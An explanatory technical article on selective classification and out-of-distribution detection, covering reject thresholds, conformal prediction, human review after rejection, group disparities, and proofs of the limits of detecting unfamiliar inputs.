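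On uncorrupted images, one of the two runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested caught 20.5% of the network's errors and the other caught 20%. Together they caught 35.5%, close to the 36.4% expected if their misses were independent, probably because one checked the image and the other checked the inside of the network. The pair still missed almost two-thirds of the errors, and their combined false alarms covered between 15% and 22% of images.

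Language checks are likely to overlap more in their failures. In Abdullahi and colleagues' tests, most of the guards and all seven general-purpose models did worse in African languages. DeepSeek-3.1, for example, fell from 98% to 81% when both conversation and policy were translated. These averages don't show whether the models failed on the same conversations, but two guards that learned mainly from English text have a common reason to fail. Semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict it also have one, since both depend on how much the model's answers vary.

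Two monitors are more likely to catch each other's misses if they use different information. A small guard model paired with a detector of unfamiliar inputs did better than a guard model 20 times larger. Semantic entropy and a probe trained on accuracy may also complement each other, because the probe can catch some errors that the model repeats and semantic entropy depends less on the subject.

Operators can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same set of known errors and counting how many get past both, separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A sample of 100 errors can be too small for this. If the true joint miss rate is 3.25%, about one such sample in six would contain at most one joint miss, and the operator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the checks were independent.

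## Setting the threshold and handling rejected inputs

Both remedies produce a number, such as a confidence of 83% or a distance from the training images. An operator still has to decide at what value the system should stop answering and what to do with the inputs it rejects.

### Chow's rule

The three-way reward for language models gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for declining, so a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than c. The same threshold applies to any system that can decline, and is called Chow's rule after Chi-Keung Chow, who studied rejection in character recognition in the 1950s.

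Operators often find it easier to set the threshold using costs. If an error costs E and passing the case to a person costs R, answering costs (1 − p) · E on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The system should answer when this is less than R, so the threshold for p is c = 1 − R/E. If a review costs $4 and an error costs $10, the system should answer when it has more than a 60% chance of being right. If an error costs $80, it needs more than a 95% chance. Some papers, including *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), use c for the cost of declining, which makes the threshold 1 − c.

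Chow's rule needs the true probability that a prediction is correct, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that this is hard to estimate with deep networks. Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on a group of inputs but gets only 80% of them right. If an error costs $10, the model should answer, because answering costs $2 on average and a review costs $4. If an error costs $80, answering costs $16 on average, so a review would be cheaper, but the system answers because 97% is above the threshold.

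Miscalibration therefore changes a decision only when it moves the confidence across the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true chance of a correct answer is 88% or 96%. Serious errors call for a threshold close to 100%, but an overconfident model assigns confidence that high to many of its answers, including wrong ones.

### Choosing a threshold from labeled data

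An operator can test several thresholds on labeled data instead of assuming the reported confidence is accurate. In this example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Each review costs $4, and the reviewer is always right.

| Threshold | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost, $10 errors | Total cost, $80 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | $1,000 | $8,000 |
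| 0.70 | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | $950 | $4,800 |
| 0.90 | 70% | 20 | 2.9% | $1,400 | $2,800 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 3 | 0.8% | $2,430 | $2,640 |

Selective classification combines a classifier with a rule for declining to answer, and each row of the table is a point on its risk-coverage curve. The best threshold is 0.70 for the cheap error and 0.99 for the expensive one. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 sends another 300 answers to review, of which 94.3% were right. That is just below the 95% that Chow's rule requires, so reviewing them saves a little money. But with 17 errors in 300 answers, the true error rate in this group could be from about 3% to 9%, so the sample is too small to show whether 0.90 or 0.99 is cheaper.

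Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with the best possible one. In this example, a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would leave no errors at 90% coverage, while ranking by the model's confidence leaves 55. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to ambiguous inputs, a classifier that is too weak, poor ranking, small samples, and imperfect training or distribution shift.

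Better calibration does little to close this gap. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently reduced the calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged, because it hardly alters how the answers rank by confidence. Histogram binning, which replaces all confidences in a range with a single value, can make selection worse because it creates ties. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. The gap widened as image corruption became more severe, so a threshold that gives 3% selective risk on familiar data may give a much higher risk after a shift.

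### Reject options learned in training

Instead of adding a threshold afterward, engineers can train a classifier to decline. *SelectiveNet* (2019) describes an early network of this kind. Besides its class predictions, the network outputs a selection value g(x) between 0 and 1, and it answers only if this value exceeds 0.5. Training minimizes

Σ g(x) · loss(x) / Σ g(x) + λ · (penalty for missing a target coverage)

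The penalty stops the network from selecting only the easiest examples. If two examples have losses of 0.1 and 2, their average loss is 1.05, but reducing the weight g from 1 to 0.1 on the harder one lowers the weighted average to 0.27. Another output classifies every training example, so the network also learns from those it would reject.

Training uses g(x) as a weight, but the deployed system turns it into a yes-or-no decision, so an example with g(x) = 0.4 still influences training even though the system would reject it. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) addresses this mismatch by making yes-or-no selections during training too.

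Deep Gamblers adds an extra class for abstention and uses that class's probability as the selection score, as *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds such a class, and uses the network's own predictions to adjust the training labels. Its CIFAR-10 comparison takes the other methods' error rates from their original papers.

| Coverage | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
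|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

Self-adaptive training has the lowest error at every coverage level, but part of its lead comes from a more accurate classifier. At 95% coverage, a perfect ranking would leave an error rate of 1.9% with the ordinary classifier and 1.1% with the self-adaptive one. This 0.8-point difference is about two-thirds of the 1.2-point improvement in the table, so self-adaptive training improves the choice of what to reject only modestly. In more recent tests on CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot also found that it narrowed the gap only slightly, and less than ensembles did.

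A learned reject option still requires choosing a threshold. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) had to tune thresholds on validation data for both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. SelectiveNet also trains for a particular coverage, so an operator who later has fewer reviewers may need to retrain it to get the best results.

The CIFAR-10 results also cover only images from known classes. The methods use difficult examples of those classes to learn when to decline, so their training doesn't specifically teach them to decline images from unfamiliar classes.

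### A softer alternative to reject-or-classify

A common way to handle both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs is to reject an input if its unfamiliarity score is above a threshold and otherwise use the classifier's probabilities. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) object that this rule ignores the classifier's output when it rejects an input and ignores the unfamiliarity score when it accepts one. The rule therefore treats an input just below the threshold the same as a typical one.

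This method adds a "neither" class and fits a curve that converts the unfamiliarity score into that class's logit. To fit the curve, it takes a labeled set of familiar images and relabels the 5% with the highest scores as "neither", so it needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Softmax then gives probabilities across the known classes and "neither" together.

Suppose an image gets a logit of 2 for "neither". If its logits for "cat" and "dog" are 4 and 1, the probabilities are 84% cat, 4% dog and 11% neither. If the cat and dog logits are −4 and −7, the probability of "neither" is 99.7%. Ordinary softmax gives 95% "cat" in both cases.

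The table compares this method with the hard rule on ImageNet, using the nearest-neighbor distance as the unfamiliarity score. For the last three sets, an error means the system assigned a known class to an unfamiliar image.

| Test images | Error, hard rule | Error, unified | ECE, hard rule | ECE, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Familiar classes, corrupted | 72.7% | 73.7% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
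| SSB-hard (near) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| NINCO (near) | 73.3% | 68.2% | 35.1% | 31.0% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6% | 14.6% |

The unified method improved results on unfamiliar images and slightly worsened them on corrupted ones. But the choice of score mattered much more. With the ASH score and the hard rule, the error on iNaturalist was only 15.9%, and the unified method lowered it by 0.2 percentage points.

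With this method, very high classifier confidence can also override the unfamiliarity score. In the earlier ReLU example, scaling up an input raised the network's logits to 26 and 17, far above a "neither" logit of 2. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that a score that grows faster than the logits would limit this problem.

In their results with the Mahalanobis score and the hard rule, the error on familiar images was 24.9% on the half of the data used to set the threshold and 34.1% on the other half. Both halves came from the same collection, so the score may have been overfitted to the first half. Operators should always check the rejection rate on data not used to fit the score or choose the threshold.

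### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can guarantee an error rate, but it gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The operator chooses how often the set may leave out the correct label, such as 10% of the time, and calibrates the method on labeled cases that the model did not see in training.

1. For each calibration case, compute a score that is higher when the model does worse, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the correct label.
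2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest. The position comes from (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900, rounded up if necessary.
3. For a new input, compute the score that each possible label would have, and include every label whose score is no higher than the 900th smallest.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. An image with probabilities of 70% for "cat", 25% for "dog" and 5% for "rabbit" would get the set {cat, dog}. An operator might act on sets with one label and send the rest to a person.

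The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Cases drawn independently from one distribution meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. Ties can only raise this chance. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the probability that the set contains the correct label, not the share of inputs the system answers.

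The guarantee holds even for a poor model, because a poor model produces larger prediction sets. But it holds only on average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. With a given calibration set of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between 88% and 92%. With only 99 cases, it could easily be 84% or 95%.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the inputs on which the system acts. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives one label to half of its inputs and both labels to the other half. The sets with both labels always contain the right one, so an overall error rate of 10% means that 20% of the single labels are wrong. An operator who acts only on single labels needs to measure the error rate on those cases directly.

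If new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer applies. If blurring pushed 30% of the scores above 0.85, for example, the sets would contain the correct label only 70% of the time. If the input is an image of an airplane, any set of cat and dog labels is wrong. The set also can't be empty in this example, because one of the two classes always has a probability of at least 50%.

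Weighting the calibration data can correct for some kinds of covariate shift. Suppose 800 of the calibration scans came from scanner A and 199 from scanner B, but a new clinic uses each scanner half the time. Giving each A scan a weight of about 0.62 and each B scan a weight of about 2.5 makes the calibration set match the new clinic's mix of scanners. The system then uses the weighted scores to find its cutoff. Weighting makes the estimated cutoff less precise, as if it came from only about 640 calibration scans.

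In general, the right weight is p(x | new) / p(x | calibration). The operator usually has to estimate it using unlabeled inputs from the new setting, and errors in the weights make the guarantee approximate. Weighting can't help with scanner C if the calibration set has no cases from it. Weighting also works only if a given input has the same chance of each label in both settings, so it can't handle new classes or a change in what a label means.

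### What happens after rejection

The value of declining an input depends on what happens to it next. The earlier example assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. If they are wrong in 5% of cases and an error costs $80, their mistakes add an average of $4 to the cost of a $4 review. The total of $8 lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%. Operators should measure the reviewers' error rate on rejected cases, since these are likely to be harder than average.

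When an answer is needed immediately, the system can fall back on a simpler model. If that model uses almost no resources and has a 70% chance of being right on the rejected input, then c is 0.7. Like a second check, a simpler model is most useful when it relies on different information, such as a few basic measurements that stay reliable when an image is blurred.

Some machines that act in the physical world can stop when the model rejects an input. A farm robot, for example, can halt and call an operator. A landing aircraft can't stop in midair, so its safe response might be to abandon the landing and try again. Such responses also interrupt the task, and a robot that halts every few minutes is not very useful.

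### Rejected eye scans in Thailand

Rejecting inputs can burden patients and staff, as it did with Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses had been sending photographs of patients' eyes to specialists and waiting up to 10 weeks for a result. The system could in principle give one in less than 10 minutes, but it was designed to reject images below a certain quality.

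Google's diabetic blindness AI rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses wasted time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed no disease. Slow internet connections added to the delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload.

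Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and it aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year. If a fifth of the screened patients had to see a specialist because their images were poor, each specialist would see 2,700 extra patients a year.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on a trial with 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images, with almost the same rate of false alarms, so the model's accuracy was not the main problem. But 31.5% of patients were referred, a figure that combines eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, gives the share of rejected images in this trial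 as 8% to 39%.

Rejecting fewer images could have let the system miss disease hidden by a blur or shadow, so the researchers kept the quality threshold and changed what happened after rejection. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, rather than having clinics refer the patient automatically. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip.

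Many studies of retinal screening exclude ungradable images from their results. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had done this. A reader of such a study learns the accuracy on the images the system accepted, but not how many patients went without a result.

### Reviewer overload

A threshold that minimizes cost may send reviewers more cases than they can handle. In the cost example, the lowest-cost threshold when each error costs $80 sends 600 of every 1,000 cases to review. If reviewers can handle only 300, the operator has to use a threshold of 0.90 instead, hire more reviewers or find a better score. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimize cost while keeping the rejection rate below a chosen maximum.

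The amount of human grading can depend heavily on the choice of system. In a study of more than 200,000 English screening visits, eight retinal screening systems flagged between 23% and 74% of visits for human grading, Retinal Physician reports. England screens 2.2 million people each year, so these rates would leave human graders with about 500,000 to 1.6 million visits.

Overloaded staff may start ignoring flags. Workers at Duke University's hospital had learned to dismiss pop-up sepsis alerts from an earlier system, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The replacement sent more targeted alerts directly to rapid response nurses. If reviewers approve rejected cases without checking them, the system's real error rate is close to what it would be with no threshold.

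Distribution shift can also suddenly overload reviewers. The detector in the earlier monitoring example would send 57 of every 1,000 inputs to review when 1% are unfamiliar, and 180 when 20% are. At 1,000 inputs a day, a team that can check 80 a day would fall behind by 100 cases a day in the second case. The operator could keep the workload constant by rejecting a fixed share of inputs, but then more unfamiliar inputs would get through. It is better to decide in advance what to do when the queue grows too long, such as pausing the system for one clinic or bringing in extra staff.

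### Uneven rejection across groups

A threshold can lower the average error rate without helping some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, ran tests on five image and text datasets on which classifiers tend to learn misleading shortcuts. On chest X-rays, for example, a classifier may learn to recognize fluid around the lungs by the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

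Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers answered fewer inputs. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related, answering half the inputs instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier answered fewer inputs, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

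Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The worst group did considerably worse with the real classifiers than with the imaginary ones. Setting a stricter threshold for this group would not help on CelebA, because it would remove right answers faster than wrong ones.

Training classifiers to have similar accuracy across groups before any rejection worked better, because declining uncertain inputs then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires group labels for the training data, which developers may not have. A customer who can only adjust the threshold may therefore be unable to fix the problem.

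Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. Lighting varied among the Thai clinics, so a patient's chance of getting an immediate result probably depended on where the nurse took the photograph. Operators should therefore measure coverage and selective risk for each group. They can also run conformal prediction separately for each group to give each its own guarantee, but every group then needs enough calibration cases.

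### Recalibration over time

A threshold can become outdated when the inputs, the model or the reviewers change. The updated Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals, and the right threshold at one hospital may change over time.

Operators need fresh labels to notice this, but reviewers normally label only the cases the system rejects, so nobody looks for confident errors among the accepted ones. Recalibrating on the reviewed cases alone would give a distorted picture. In the English screening model described in Retinal Physician, people grade every case the system flags as positive and check a sample of the negatives. One evaluation of this approach used a random 10% sample.

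Suppose a system accepts 700 cases a day with a selective risk of 2.9%, and reviewers check a random 10% of them. In a week they would check 490 cases and expect to find about 14 errors. If the error rate doubled, they would expect about 28, a large enough increase to notice. The operator could then use these checked accepted cases and the rejected ones to choose a new threshold. Each rejected case should have a tenth of the weight of a checked accepted case, because reviewers checked every rejected case but only one in ten of the accepted ones.

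## What neither approach can guarantee

A threshold can stop unfamiliar inputs only if their scores differ from those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that no score from an ordinary classifier reliably separates the two. Learning theorists have proved more broadly that no method that learns only from familiar inputs can work for every kind of unfamiliar input.

### Missing and irrelevant features

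Telling cats from dogs doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that distinguish an airplane, and Li and colleagues reproduced this problem in small networks. They trained one network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. It classified the familiar categories with 95% accuracy, but the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54. Another network, trained to tell cars from trucks, labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

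To measure how well an ImageNet classifier's features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best, the researchers trained a linear classifier on features from both. A real detector could not do this without examples of the unfamiliar images. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method, which is a little too strong. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer has lost.

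A distance score can fail even when the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ, because the familiar data don't show which differences will matter. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions for each unfamiliar set raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required the unfamiliar images, and the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

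### Uncertainty about the label

Low confidence means that the classifier does not strongly favor one label, which can happen on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label may be correct. Li and colleagues found that classifiers had much lower confidence on these photographs than on other familiar ones. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

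Classifiers can also be confident about unfamiliar images. Pictures of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, but the scores used to detect unfamiliar images did no better than chance at separating them from familiar ones. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two-thirds of unfamiliar ones.

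The researchers also tested BART, a language model trained on MultiNLI to judge how two sentences are related. Score thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, so they did no better than a detector that ignored its input. The same thresholds accepted 83% to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia.

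### Larger models, ensembles and outlier exposure

Larger models trained on more data do better. The table gives Li and colleagues' FPR95 figures for softmax confidence. The classes in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger ImageNet collection and don't overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones.

| Model | ImageNet-OOD | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 71% | 74% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% | 70% |
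| ViT-G/14, pretrained on internet-scale data | 56% | 48% | 45% |

Even with the largest model, the linear classifier that had access to unfamiliar images scored more than 0.05 below a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Some improvements from pretraining also occurred because the "unfamiliar" classes were not entirely new to the models. Detection on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models whose pretraining had included the larger ImageNet collection.

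The objection to ensembles and Bayesian networks is that their uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. In one experiment illustrating this, researchers fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from an ImageNet network, using three classes. With more training data, uncertainty about the layer's weights shrank and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a single set of weights.

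This experiment is weak evidence against deep ensembles, which it did not test. Enough data can determine the weights of one linear layer, but a full network can fit the same familiar data in many more ways.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on shifted images (corrupted images and photos of the same classes from other collections). Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy on familiar data, but they added the outliers during brief extra training, whereas Li and colleagues used them throughout 100 training passes. The loss on shifted images matters more than the loss on familiar ones to a hospital that wants its model to keep working with a new scanner.

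Adding an "other" class had a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Modeling the density of inputs

A system could model how common different inputs are without using the classifier. For example, it could use a normalizing flow, a network that calculates a probability density p(x) for each input x, and reject inputs with low density.

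Flows trained on CIFAR-10 often assign a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) suggests that such models capture low-level statistics instead of what a picture shows. Fitting the familiar data better doesn't necessarily help. In *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained models did at least as well as fully trained ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and mostly better.

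Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem would remain even if the model knew the exact density. Density depends on how the data represent an input. If a reversible function f converts x to another form, the density becomes

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose each input is a number x between 0 and 1, with density 2x. Storing x² or x³ instead preserves all the information but changes which inputs look unusual.

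| Stored value | Density for x = 0.1 | Density for x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x³ | 6.7 | 0.74 |

A density threshold could reject 0.1 and accept 0.9 in the first row, and do the reverse in the last. It could not distinguish the two inputs in the middle row. Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality tests, which reject inputs with unusually high or unusually low density, have the same problem.

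The likelihood ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) stays the same under an invertible change of coordinates, because both densities change by the same factor. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the ratio as a principled method and not just a fix for density models. But it requires a model of the unfamiliar inputs.

The best way to score inputs for unfamiliarity depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution centered on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centered extremely far to the left describes the familiar inputs terribly but reaches 0.92, because it rates larger inputs as less familiar. This is no reason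 to prefer bad density models, since if the unfamiliar inputs were centered on −2 instead, the perfect model would still reach 0.86 and the bad one only 0.08.

Researchers are still working on fixes. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, distorts each image before the flow scores it, distorting images more if they are less similar to a stored set of familiar ones. This improved detection even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so the comparison with stored images may account for much of the improvement. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still described high likelihoods for unfamiliar inputs as limiting the reliability of these scores. The problem seems to be much rarer in tabular data, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly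 Detection?* (2026) sets out to explain why.

### Proofs, examples and replies

If a classifier produces identical features for a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, no score computed from those features can separate them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, any single score has exactly the same distribution on some unfamiliar data as on the familiar data. A test based on that score flags those unfamiliar inputs only as often as familiar ones. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that every detector does no better than guessing on some unfamiliar distribution.

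These proofs apply to every detector, so they don't show that classifiers are a worse basis for detection than anything else. They also don't show how often such distributions occur in practice. Li and colleagues rely on experiments for that, some of which they designed to make the failure visible, such as showing images of dogs to a network trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes. Their evidence is convincing for new classes that resemble familiar ones, but less so for very different images, which the best post-hoc scores detect well.

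The argument is also somewhat weaker if the aim is to catch wrong answers, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. A photograph with several plausible labels is familiar, but flagging it may be sensible because the classifier could easily choose the wrong one. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so BART may have judged many SNLI pairs correctly, and accepting those would not be a failure. The argument still holds for new classes, because confidently labeling a dog "truck" is a failure under either aim.

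Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies directly to the argument, calling the two findings complementary. The study began with a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, much worse than chance. The score was low because the benchmark mistakenly counted memos as unfamiliar. The model had trained on memos, and the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

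An extremely poor result can therefore come from a faulty test rather than a limit of the method, but this doesn't seem to explain the failures on standard benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 common pairs of datasets for the same mistake. The check flagged only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that to the difficulty of the pair.

In 19 corrected tests, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, while detectors that saw only familiar data did worse. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, for example, the classifier reached 0.88 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60. This supports Li and colleagues' point about irrelevant features. The model often has the information needed to tell the two kinds of input apart, but the familiar data don't show which part to use.

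Training without labels may produce broader features, but it does not guarantee that a model can detect unfamiliar inputs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if what the model learns is independent of the labels that define the familiar classes. For instance, a model that learned only the backgrounds of animal photographs could not flag a new kind of animal against a familiar background.

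### What "learnable" means

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any method could solve the problem with enough familiar data. They consider a system h that either assigns an input to a known class or rejects it as unfamiliar. If a share π of inputs is unfamiliar, its overall error, or risk, in a situation D is

R_D(h) = (1 − π) · R_in(h) + π · R_out(h)

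R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs, counting wrongful rejections as errors. R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts. A situation D consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and a value of π.

An algorithm A receives a set S of n familiar examples and produces a system A(S). Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if a single algorithm satisfies

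average of R_D(A(S)) − lowest possible R_D(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every situation D in the collection, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The average is over random training sets, and the lowest possible risk is over the systems that the chosen type of model can represent. In plain words, one algorithm must get as close as desired to the best available system, whichever situation it faces, with a number of familiar examples that its designer can fix in advance.

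### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap

The simplest impossibility result is that no system can perfectly separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs when some inputs can come from either distribution. Suppose half of the familiar inputs are type A and half are type B, while half of the unfamiliar inputs are type B and half are type C. The system should accept A and reject C. Accepting B lets through half of the unfamiliar inputs, and rejecting it turns away half of the familiar ones.

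| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Risk if the system accepts B | Risk if the system rejects B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they look the same in both cases, and no algorithm can tell from them which row applies, even with a million more examples. An algorithm that accepts B is 40 points worse than the best system in the second row, and one that rejects B is 40 points worse than the best system in the first. One that decides by coin toss is 20 points worse on average in both rows.

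Fang and colleagues express the problem as a condition that must hold for every π:

lowest R_D = (1 − π) · lowest R_in + π · lowest R_out

In this example, accepting every input makes R_in zero and rejecting every input makes R_out zero, so the right side is zero. No single system makes both zero, and the left side is 5% when π is 10%. The condition therefore fails, and detection is not learnable. Fang and colleagues note that some near test sets may involve this kind of overlap, and they leave open when detecting near inputs is feasible.

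Knowing π, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, would settle the choice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite some overlap when π is known. An operator who knew that 10% of inputs were unfamiliar would accept B. The system would still have a risk of 5%, because "learnable" means that a detector can get close to the lowest possible risk, which may still be high.

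### Conditions that make detection possible

Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and the algorithm must either accept or reject a new input that falls in one. If it accepts such inputs, it may accept every unfamiliar input, because they might all lie in the gaps, but if it rejects them, it may reject most new familiar inputs. Fang and colleagues proved that this makes detection unlearnable for models of limited capacity, and Garov and Chaudhuri extended the result to models of any capacity.

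There is also a proof that no algorithm can guarantee a risk below π(1 − π) across all situations where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a system that accepts every input.

Fang and colleagues identify several conditions that do make detection learnable:

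- The number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough.
- Only a finite number of familiar distributions are possible, and for each of them one system can do nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it.
- All inputs lie in a bounded region, and a gap of at least a known width separates the familiar from the unfamiliar ones.
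- A perfect system exists within a model class of limited complexity, and the inputs spread fairly evenly over a known region, so that unfamiliar inputs can't all crowd into a tiny gap.

Some of these conditions are easier to meet in theory than in practice. The number of possible digital images is finite, for example, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 images. No training set could cover a useful fraction of them. The condition about a gap is more promising, and it fits the better results on far test sets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that most detectors improve significantly as the unfamiliar classes become more different from the familiar ones.

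### Letting the sample size depend on the data

Fang and colleagues' definition requires a single sample size that works for every situation in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and propose a weaker, non-uniform version. The algorithm must still eventually stop and reach the desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution of familiar inputs, which is unknown.

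Suppose a gap wider than τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. An algorithm can then accept every input within a distance τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its only errors are rejections of familiar inputs that are farther than τ from every example. It can keep collecting examples until it accepts, say, 95% of a new sample of familiar inputs.

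The number of examples the algorithm needs depends on how varied the familiar inputs are. If they fall into 100 equally common clusters, each smaller than τ and far from the others, the algorithm needs about 300 examples before it accepts 95% of new familiar inputs on average. With 10,000 clusters, it needs about 30,000. No fixed number of examples is enough for every number of clusters, so detection is not uniformly learnable, but the algorithm eventually succeeds in each case.

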